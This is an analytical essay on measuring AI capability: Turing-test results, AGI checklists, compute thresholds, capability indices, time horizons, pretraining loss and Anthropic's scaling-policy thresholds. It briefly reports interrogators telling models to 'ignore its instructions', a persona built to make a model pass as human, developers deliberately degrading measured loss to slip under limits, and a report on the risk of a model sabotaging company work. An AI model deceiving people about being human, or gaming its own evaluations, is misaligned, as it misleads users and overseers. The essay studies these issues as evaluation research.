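Jones and Bergen ran a more careful version for *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. In each game, an interrogator chatted for up to five minutes with a person and an AI system on a split screen, then chose the one that seemed human. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and analysed 1,023 games.

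An interrogator who guesses at random will pick the AI as the human half the time, so a system passes if it is picked at a rate not significantly below 50%. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators weren't just guessing. They also tested two of the language models with two sets of instructions. One told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human and gave it background information such as recent news. The other added a persona, a slightly nerdy 19-year-old who liked video games, usually wrote fewer than five words, never ended a sentence with a full stop and did not pretend to know much about the world.

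| System | Chosen as human, Prolific | Chosen as human, undergraduates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 75.5% | 69.2% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 64.7% | 45.4% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 47.1% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 42.1% | 27.7% |
| ELIZA | 27.4% | 18.3% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 25.4% | 16.7% |

When GPT-4.5 used the persona, interrogators picked it as the human in 73% of games overall, significantly more often than they picked the actual person. Without the persona, they picked it in 36%. Meta's Llama 3.1 passed in both groups with the persona. Without it, both models passed with the Prolific group but failed with the undergraduates.

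The 50% standard is much stricter than Turing's prediction, which a machine would fulfil by winning 30% of its games. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, won 20 of its 73 games on Prolific, two wins short of passing 30%, so 30% cannot be a good pass mark for intelligence. Some interrogators chose ELIZA as the human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI, a reason that would have made little sense in 1950.

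One objection to the 2025 result is that GPT-4.5 owed its success to a persona that people had written. Jones and Bergen had compared five prompts and seven models beforehand and kept the combinations that did best. They reply that people also wrote ELIZA's rules, and that a developer could train a model to behave this way permanently. Their reply seems right. Choosing a good prompt is an ordinary part of elicitation, and the result shows what GPT-4.5 can do with a well-chosen one.

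The persona also seems to fit the spirit of the game, since Turing expected a successful machine to hide some of its abilities. In his own sample dialogue, the witness declines to write a sonnet, saying it never could write poetry, and then pauses for thirty seconds before getting an addition wrong.

A better objection is that the interrogators could have questioned the witnesses more effectively. About 61% of games included small talk, and only 12% included questions about knowledge or reasoning. The most successful interrogators said something strange or used a known trick for disrupting language models, such as telling the witness to ignore its instructions, but few tried this. An informed panel might have identified GPT-4.5 more often, although participants who knew a lot about language models were not consistently better at it. Premise 2 therefore holds for a five-minute test with ordinary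 people, but this experiment doesn't show whether it holds for a long test with expert judges.

Premise 1 is harder to defend. One of the reasons that most often led to a correct verdict was that a witness didn't know something and so had to be the human. A machine now has to appear ignorant to pass, and a more capable one that answered every question well would fail. Jones and Bergen argue that tricks of style cannot be the whole explanation, because the machine had to seem more human than a real person in every game it won. But they also conclude that the test measures humanlikeness, and intelligence only indirectly. Rapaport (2026) is closer to Turing, holding that whether people take a language model to be intelligent matters more than what intelligence "really is". GPT-4.5's result is important in itself on that view, but it is still weak evidence of whether the model could learn an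 unfamiliar job.

### Metaculus's four conditions for weak generality

If a narrow system can pass one test by a shortcut, an obvious repair is to require several different tests at once. The best-known list of this kind is Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, a question that Anthony (2020) opened on the forecasting website in January 2020. A single system has to do all of the following:

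- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner silver medal
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd challenge, such as the larger WinoGrande set
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and having trained on fewer than ten SAT papers
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play

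The full text, which Our World in Data (2023) reproduces, is also meant to stop developers from bundling separate programs. For example, the system should be unified enough to explain its reasoning on an exam problem or describe its progress while playing. A public demonstration or a credible statement from the developer can settle the question. If people disagree, the question's author and two experts vote.

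In December 2024, the median forecast on Metaculus was that this would happen by 11 December 2026. In late October 2025, Anthony's question was still open and the estimate had slipped by ten months, to 17 October 2027, even though language models had improved enormously in the meantime.

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. A list of conditions is complete only when the last one is, so if the four conditions are met at times T₁ to T₄, the date of the milestone is

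$$T = \max(T_1, T_2, T_3, T_4)$$

Faster progress on the other three does not change this date. The uncertainties also compound. If each condition independently had a 90% chance of being met by some date, the chance of all four being met by then would be only 66%.

The last condition to be met may be one that nobody is trying to meet. The Loebner Prize no longer exists, and Metaculus's moderators have read its silver medal as requiring well-informed judges who try to expose the machine, so Jones and Bergen's experiment does not clearly count. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) calls the Loebner condition the hardest of the four because it is the only adversarial one. For the exam condition, a company that trains on much of the internet will struggle to show that its data contained fewer than ten SAT papers. The Montezuma's Revenge condition allows 100 hours of practice,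 about a tenth of what Atari researchers usually allowed, and the companies with the best models have little commercial reason to try it. Conditions can therefore remain unmet because nobody has documented the training data or attempted the test, even if a system has all the abilities the list's author had in mind.

Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, suggested in a March 2026 post that only the Atari condition was left. He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the exam. But the question requires a single system to meet all the conditions. The exam result is also described as roughly 75% accuracy, which is different from beating 75% of students. Later models may well satisfy all three conditions, but somebody would have to test one of them on the whole list.

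The list can also fail in the opposite direction, by passing a system that was only trained for its tests. A developer could give an existing language model extra training on exam problems, pronoun questions and one Atari game. The result would be a single network, and it might meet the conditions without being any better at tasks outside the list. Requiring four tests makes this harder, but a developer could still find a separate shortcut for each one.

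### The ten-domain definition of AGI

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) replaces the miscellaneous list with a theory. It defines AGI as a system at least as good as a well-educated adult at every one of that adult's mental abilities. To measure this, it uses the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists drew up from a century of test results. The paper takes ten domains from the theory and gives each 10 points, and a system that scores all 100 counts as AGI.

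| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

This design avoids two weaknesses of Metaculus's list. The domains come from research on people that predates the argument about AI, so nobody chose them to favour or exclude a particular model. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which proposes rules for judging claims about AGI, credits the definition for this, because a developer cannot drop an awkward domain after seeing the results without openly revising the standard. Hendrycks and colleagues also specify tasks rather than fixed sets of questions,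 so a tester can use the best questions available at the time. Two testers may therefore give the same model different scores, a drawback Hendrycks and colleagues accept.

Most criticism has been about the total score. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that adding up the domain scores lets great strength in one domain hide a complete lack of ability in another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can be called generally intelligent, whatever it scores elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system with a total of 90% and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores.

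Ying and colleagues used a geometric mean for their games. The same method would give GPT-5 a total of zero because it scored zero on memory. If its memory score rose to just 1 point out of 10, the geometric mean would rise to about 49%, while the ordinary total would rise only from 57% to 58%. Neither total reflects the change very well, which is a good reason to report the separate scores.

At 100% the method of averaging doesn't matter, because every task has to be complete, and the definition then has the same problem as Metaculus's list. One of its tasks, worth a single point, is pointer fluency, such as drawing as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds. Taken literally, the definition would not count a system as AGI until it could do this, even if it could do everything else a well-educated adult can do.

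Memory is a more serious obstacle, and people disagree about what would overcome it. Hendrycks and colleagues regard very long prompts and external search as workarounds that hide the lack of a real long-term memory. Yet the harness that raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 to nearly 100% worked by preserving the model's earlier reasoning, and people also rely on notebooks. The difference between notes and memory should appear over weeks of work, because an employee with good notes but no memory would have to reread everything each morning and would eventually have too much to read.

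No recent score shows how far this has changed. AI Frontiers described visual processing and continual learning as the largest remaining challenges, and both as tractable. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the published 57% describes a model from 2025.

### Moved goalposts and poor indicators

The argument about what a pass means intensified in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman said that he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that no test is generally accepted. It also warns against combining the achievements of different systems. Within days of these statements, OpenAI announced a proof about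 the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous problem in the mathematics of fluids, but a stronger internal model had produced it and Astra had only helped to check it.

Those who believe that AGI is here often accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts. People said that chess, Go and conversation required real intelligence until machines managed them. If every success leads to a new demand, no evidence can count in favour of machine intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues, including the well-known sceptic Gary Marcus, complain that AGI has become a "constantly moving goalpost".

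Sceptics answer that a pass can reveal a fault in the test. Before 2019 it was reasonable to think that only a program with common sense could solve Winograd schemas. Then a program without common sense solved them, and it would have been irrational to keep trusting the test. Scientists treat other instruments the same way. If a pregnancy test gives positive results for men, doctors conclude that the test is faulty.

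Each description fits some cases. A reasonable way to tell which one applies is to check whether the objector stated the objection before the result and named a further test that would answer it. Someone who does both has taken a risk, because the system might pass the further test too.

The objections to the Winograd challenge do well by this standard. Hofstadter's email came eight years before the test was passed, though he did not propose another test. In 2013 Charles Ortiz and others suggested a further test, in which programs would also have to explain their choice of pronoun. Marcus also does well, because he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had already proposed ten varied tasks and said that completing eight would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus referred to this list when he answered Huang.

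A weaker objection comes from Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, reports that Goertzel finds Astra lacking a creative spark. He may be right, but in the reported remark he does not say what Astra would have to produce to change his mind. *How to test for artificial general intelligence* calls the original Turing test insufficient and proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" to replace it, so its critics at least have a stated test to hold it to.

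The criterion indicates how much trust an objection deserves, not whether it is true. Nobody can foresee every shortcut, and a researcher who discovers after a pass that the answers were in the training data has a valid objection. A late objection needs its own evidence, which testing the system on new questions can often provide. If the system does just as well on them, the researcher should withdraw the objection.

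Jones and Bergen cite a count of more than 800 claims and counter-arguments about the Turing test, so a sceptic can find an early objection to suit almost any result. The further test is therefore the more demanding half of the criterion, especially if the objector says in advance what score would be enough.

People who announce success can also change the standard, by making it easier to meet. Musser observes that researchers used to redraw the boundary between humans and machines after each advance to keep the two apart, whereas AI companies have recently tried to remove it. He writes that, by some older definitions, AGI arrived several years ago. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford said in 2023 that it had arrived, on the grounds that language models could already do things nobody had trained them to do. OpenAI and Microsoft, by contrast, reportedly considered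 a definition based on $100 billion in profit.

The same criterion works for these claims if it is applied to the definition instead of the objection. The consultancy Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* (2026) declared that Astra met a definition the firm had published 13 months earlier. The definition is undemanding, since it covers work in a specific domain under close supervision, which many researchers would not call general. But a reader can compare Astra with a definition that existed before the model did, which Huang's statement doesn't allow.

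## Quantities used in place of tests: compute, capability indices, task length and prediction loss

A law or safety policy that depends on one benchmark needs rewriting once AI systems master that benchmark. Policy makers and researchers have therefore looked for quantities that keep changing as systems improve, so that a regulator can set a threshold and later move it without designing a new test. The main candidates are the amount of computing used to train a model, an index that combines many benchmarks, the length of the tasks a model can complete, and how accurately it predicts text. All four are only indirect indicators of danger. The index and the task length also depend on collections of tests, which AI systems can master too.

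### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer's chips carry out to train a model. For an ordinary language model, a common rule of thumb is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here N is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training text. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so training took about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

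The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. Llama 3.1's training compute falls between the two thresholds.

A developer can calculate training compute before training begins, so a compute threshold, unlike a test of ability, lets the law impose duties before the model exists. It also avoids arguments about harnesses and elicitation. But 10<sup>26</sup> operations does not correspond to any particular dangerous ability, and the relationship between compute and ability keeps changing.

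Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, many of them considerably fewer. Some were among the most capable models in the world when they were released. Companies usually keep these figures secret, and outsiders had generally guessed too high.

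A small example shows how better algorithms wear away a fixed line. Suppose that in 2026 a model needs 10<sup>26</sup> operations to reach some dangerous ability, and that improvements in training cut the requirement by a factor of four each year. After t years the requirement is

$$\frac{10^{26}}{4^{t}}$$

That is 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 2027 and about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> in 2028. A law with a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> would stop covering such models almost at once, and one with a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> would stop after about 20 months. To keep up, legislators would have to divide the threshold by four every year. After five years, a threshold that started at 10<sup>26</sup> would be near 10<sup>23</sup>, and far more developers would have to comply.

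The factor of four is only an illustration. To estimate the real rate, Epoch AI combines its capabilities index with data on training compute and works out how much of the improvement came from using more compute and how much from better software. There may be no single rate, because many improvements help large training runs more than small ones, as *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains. In its invented example, a new network design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10<sup>20</sup> operations and four times as efficient at 10<sup>25</sup>. A regulator who measured the gain in a small experiment would badly underestimate how fast better software was weakening the compute threshold.

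Training compute also leaves out the computing a model uses while it answers. OpenAI's o3, for example, scored higher on ARC-AGI-1 when it used far more computing per puzzle, with no further training.

Anthropic recommends lowering the compute threshold. In IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, company co-founder Sam McCandlish said that Anthropic had called 10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs a starting point when it supported the California bill, and that since June it had recommended 10<sup>25</sup> for large developers. He expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. On the assumptions in the example above, though, a tenfold cut gains only 20 months. McCandlish also wants regulators to consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

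backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draws a more worrying conclusion. Many proposals for international agreements on AI rely on monitoring the largest data centres. If leading models need less compute than their designers assumed, a developer could train a dangerous one in a smaller centre that nobody is watching. A reply points out that Kaplan's statement covers most Claude models, not all, and that the strongest ones, such as Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10<sup>26</sup>. If so, the American line still catches the models that matter most, at least for now.

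### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale for comparing models over time. Averaging the scores would not work, because developers test their models on different benchmarks and old benchmarks become too easy. Epoch AI borrows a method from educational testing called item response theory, which estimates the ability of the models and the difficulty of the benchmarks together. Its formula is

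$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

C is the capability of model m and D is the difficulty of benchmark b. The function σ turns the difference between them into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope α is large for benchmarks where a small gain in capability produces a large gain in score.

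The method can compare two models that have no test in common, as long as results from other models link their tests. Suppose models A and B took different tests, a third model, L, took both, and both tests have a slope of 1.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | not taken |
| L | 88% | 27% |
| B | not taken | 50% |

The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so we can set the easy test's difficulty at 0. Under the formula, a score of 73% means that a model is 1 unit above the test's difficulty, and 88% means 2 units above. A's capability is therefore 1 and L's is 2. L scored 27% on the hard test, which puts it 1 unit below that test's difficulty, so the difficulty is 3. B scored 50% on the hard test, so its capability is also 3, 2 units above A's. The formula also predicts the missing scores, 95% for B on the easy test and 12% for A on the hard one. If L had not taken both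 tests, we could not place A and B on the same scale.

With real data the numbers never fit perfectly, so Epoch AI looks for the values that come closest to all the scores at once. The units are conventional. Lewis notes that GPT-5's score went from 2.7 to 150 only because Epoch AI changed the scale. Anyone setting a threshold at 150 would have to specify which version of the index they meant.

In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, 24 points above GPT-5, which was released 15 months earlier. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the score as above the earlier trend for reasoning models. Epoch AI also found an earlier acceleration, with the best score growing almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the previous two years, around the time companies began training models to reason at length.

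People disagree about what these accelerations mean. Lewis suspects that part of the 2024 change comes from the tests, because many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared at the same time as the reasoning models, which were strong in those subjects. nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of posts on LessWrong, analyses the companies separately and finds that progress roughly doubled in speed at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic only in late 2025. The 1.9-fold acceleration that METR estimates at Anthropic could then be the same change happening later, though EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), which reports the estimate, warns that the cause is uncertain.

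A single number also hides differences between abilities. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. On software engineering alone, Astra scores 164 and Fable 167. If the danger were automated hacking, the overall index might rank the two models in the wrong order.

A record score also does not show that a model can do a job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

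The estimates are uncertain too. In Epoch AI's figures from the end of 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 154, with a confidence interval of about 152 to 158, and GPT-5.2 scored 152, with an interval of 149 to 157. Gemini 3 Pro would have crossed a policy threshold of 153 and GPT-5.2 would not, although the data could not reliably separate them.

### METR's time horizon

Index scores mean little to people who do not follow AI closely. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed a more familiar unit, the time a person needs to do the same work. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a human expert takes on tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time.

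METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete the tasks as quickly as they can, and usually takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. It then runs the model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks and checks for cheating. Finally it fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. With logarithms to base 2, the curve is

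$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big)$$

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and β sets the steepness of the curve. This is the same formula as the capability index, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. For a model with a horizon of one hour and a β of 0.7, it gives these chances of success:

| Human time for the task | 15 min | 30 min | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours |
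|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 80% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 20% |

A company that cares about reliability might prefer the 80% horizon, which for this model is only 15 minutes. For someone with bad intentions who can keep trying, even a 20% chance could be enough. But repeated attempts help less than the table suggests, because a model tends to fail at the same tasks every time. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, and always failed at another third.

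The name misleads many readers. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and models usually finish such tasks several times faster. It does not mean that the model can do whatever an employee does in two hours, because METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can check the answers, while most jobs involve other people, unclear goals and knowledge built up over years. The horizon also depends on which people are timed. According to Lewis, METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as the hired professionals at tasks taken from maintaining METR's code, so a "ten-hour task" may take one hour for someone who knows the project.

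The fitted curve can also produce odd estimates. In March 2025 the leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had an estimated horizon of 59 minutes. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the model succeeded at nearly 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, which suggests a longer horizon, but its failure at every task of two to four hours pulled the whole curve down. The critique also faults people for drawing large conclusions about AI from just 14 samples.

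In a more troubling case from Lewis, changing all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes in the data lowers its horizon by about 25%. Success at every short task makes the best-fitting curve steeper, so it drops to 50% at a shorter task length. A developer could therefore improve its model and see its measured horizon fall further below a threshold.

By 2026 the time-horizon measure had reached the limit of what its tasks could measure. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. A passage reproduced on the Chinese site 53AI gives METR's estimate for the model as "at least" 16 hours, at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. The confidence interval was very wide. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs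 tasks both shorter and longer than that, and it had very few long enough that the model was likely to fail them. A time horizon can in principle grow without limit, but making new long tasks is slow and expensive because a person has to spend days on each one to establish its length.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities needed for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. METR's November update adds much longer tasks and some that need judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially. But when models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff judged none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A long horizon on tasks a program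 can check is therefore weak evidence about work that needs judgement, such as choosing what to research next.

### Pretraining loss

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token of an enormous amount of text. The loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

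Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and n is the number of tokens. If the model gives every correct token a probability of one half, the loss is 0.69. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. Researchers also call L the log-perplexity.

Measuring loss requires no written questions or human players, and no model can reach zero loss while text remains partly unpredictable. There is also reason to expect loss to reflect ability, since working out what a computer program does helps to predict its next line. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that tracking progress in prediction is key to understanding progress in AI. He published the company's own figures in support of a call for limits that developers would share.

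*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives loss figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same hidden sample of OpenAI's code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (METR, 2026), Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Going from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years at the old rate but takes less than one at the new rate.

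Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the figures as evidence against the view that pretraining had stopped yielding gains. It is less clear whether they show a lasting acceleration. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, objects that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, so the sudden fall in loss may be the results of two years of ordinary research appearing all at once. If so, OpenAI was catching up, and extending the steep line into 2027 would be a mistake. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that the hidden sample is small and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can alter the loss by itself. He thinks such effects are unlikely to explain the shape of the whole graph.

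The most serious weakness of prediction loss is that it does not measure the effects of training after pretraining. Developers taught models to reason at length in this later stage, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary by oaoage, reports Kaplan's comparison of loss with Anthropic's version of the capability index.

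| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same prediction loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on the capability index. That gap is about as large as the one between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's version of the index. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. A regulator who tracked only loss would have missed most of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025.

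A limit on loss could make this worse. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, explains that it would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. Companies could also worsen a model's measured loss on purpose. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, remark that someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Its loss would be terrible on any text containing a Z, so it could stay within a limit meant for much weaker models. They still think that a limit on loss would be better than nothing and could work alongside other measures.

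Pachocki himself names four difficulties, according to Larsen and colleagues. One is that loss doesn't capture progress made outside pretraining, and another is that companies' figures are hard to compare. Anthropic measures loss on its own code, so an outsider can compare how fast the two companies' losses fall but not the losses themselves. The lowest achievable loss is also unknown. If it is 0.60, a fall from 0.70 to 0.68 closes a fifth of the remaining gap, but if it is 0.30, the same fall closes only a twentieth.

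Nobody can know which abilities correspond to a given loss until somebody tests a model that has reached it. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the graph. OpenAI knows that a model with a loss of 0.76 was good at mathematics because mathematicians could examine its proofs. It had no comparable evidence about a loss of 0.68 when it made its prediction.

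### Whether a threshold needs equal steps

Lewis has a more general objection to all such measures of ability. On a thermometer, going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase in temperature as going from 20 to 30. He argues that no scale of AI capability has equal steps in this sense, so a graph can't show whether AI progress is speeding up or how much better one model is than another.

The size of each step on the capability index depends on the function σ. Under σ, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% as two, but other functions can fit the scores just as well and would give different distances. Loss has equal units of prediction error, but Lewis compares it with human reaction time, where reacting twice as fast does not make someone twice as intelligent.

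His best example is the rise in time horizon from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If capability grew in proportion to the horizon, this one update would have added more capability than the whole earlier history of computing, which few people believe. On a logarithmic scale, the update is about 1.3 doublings, while going from one minute to 293 takes more than eight. The logarithmic scale seems more sensible, but the data do not show that every doubling is an equal gain in ability.

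The objection does much more damage to claims about speed than to thresholds. A freezer alarm has to go off when the food is too warm, and it would work even if the marks on its thermometer were unevenly spaced. More formally, if f is any function that always increases, then

$$C_m \ge T \quad\text{exactly when}\quad f(C_m) \ge f(T)$$

A model over the threshold T stays over it however much we stretch or squeeze the scale. The threshold only requires that models be in the correct order, and Lewis accepts that test scores roughly preserve this order.

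A useful threshold should also give early warning, because safeguards take months to build, and here the spacing of the scale does have some effect. Suppose a company uses the same two Opus models to estimate when a model will reach a horizon of 167 hours, about a month of work. That will take 22 more updates if each adds 426 minutes, as the last one did, but only three if each multiplies the horizon by 2.45, as the last one also did. The difference comes entirely from the choice of scale, though two models are far too few for a real forecast.

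The company can choose between these forecasts without knowing which scale is true, by checking which kind of curve has described past models better. METR did this in 2025 and found that exponential growth fitted the horizons much better than a straight line. The forecast still depends on which years are included. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that using only models from 2024 and 2025 brought the estimated arrival of month-long tasks forward by about two and a half years. A careful company would prepare for the earlier date.

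A quantity used in place of a test must rank models correctly by the dangerous ability, not just by general ability, and this is harder than it looks. Anthropic's index ranks o3 well above GPT-4.5, but prediction loss ranks GPT-4.5 above o3. A company that used loss alone to decide which models needed closer testing would have examined GPT-4.5 first, although o3 was stronger at the kind of reasoning that most worries people who study misuse.

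## Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research: five wordings and a disputed crossing

Anthropic wrote its threshold for automated AI research to identify when AI systems greatly speed up the development of their successors. Such a speed-up could produce models with other dangerous abilities faster than anyone could prepare safeguards for them. The company has worded the threshold in five main ways since 2023. In a document dated 9 November 2026, Anthropic concluded that its newest model had not met the latest version. On 10 November, it told prospective investors that the company had met that version.

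The wordings below come from Versions 2.2 (2025), 3.0 (2026) and 3.4 (2026) of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Version 3.4 includes a log of changes.

| Version | What would cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | A model can replicate and adapt on its own |
| 2.1, March 2025 | A model can "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic" |
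| 3.0, February 2026 | A model could "compress two years" of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one |
| 3.1, April 2026 | AI doubles the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, as opposed to researchers' productivity |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Anthropic can "observe or expect" such a doubling, automation is plausibly a large part of the cause, and the trend would probably bring even more acceleration. A model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers would also count. |

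### From self-copying models to an entry-level researcher

The 2023 threshold described a model that could acquire money and computing power, run copies of itself and keep going without human help. In October 2024 Anthropic turned this into a checkpoint. If a model reached it, Anthropic would run more tests and prepare stronger safeguards sooner, but the safeguards would no longer become compulsory. Anthropic explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were, and had since decided that these abilities did not call for the next level of protection.

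Anthropic tested for the checkpoint with fairly ordinary software tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. Under version 2.2, it could treat a model that failed this test as safely below its AI research thresholds too. This shortcut had probably stopped working by early 2026, when METR measured time horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

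The October 2024 revision also added a threshold for AI research, which Anthropic split in two in March 2025 to make clear which abilities needed which safeguards. The lower threshold, AI R&D-4, was the ability to do the work of an entry-level researcher. A model that crossed it would need security against theft by criminals and other non-state attackers, and Anthropic would have to explain in writing how it had addressed the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. The higher threshold, AI R&D-5, was the ability to cause a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, and it required security against state-backed attackers.

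The lower threshold requires a model to "fully automate" a junior researcher's job, so a model that did 95% of the job would not cross it, even if thousands of copies were already speeding up everyone else's work. Anthropic could therefore reach the higher threshold first. An entry-level job also includes projects that last for months, which no short test can reproduce.

In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4. But in its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admitted that the threshold was increasingly difficult to rule out and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Its policy at the time was to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless the company could show otherwise. Anthropic did not concede that this rule applied to Opus 4.6, but it published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's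 work, much like the explanation that a crossing would have required. This was sensible because the protective work went ahead while people still disagreed about whether the model had crossed the threshold.

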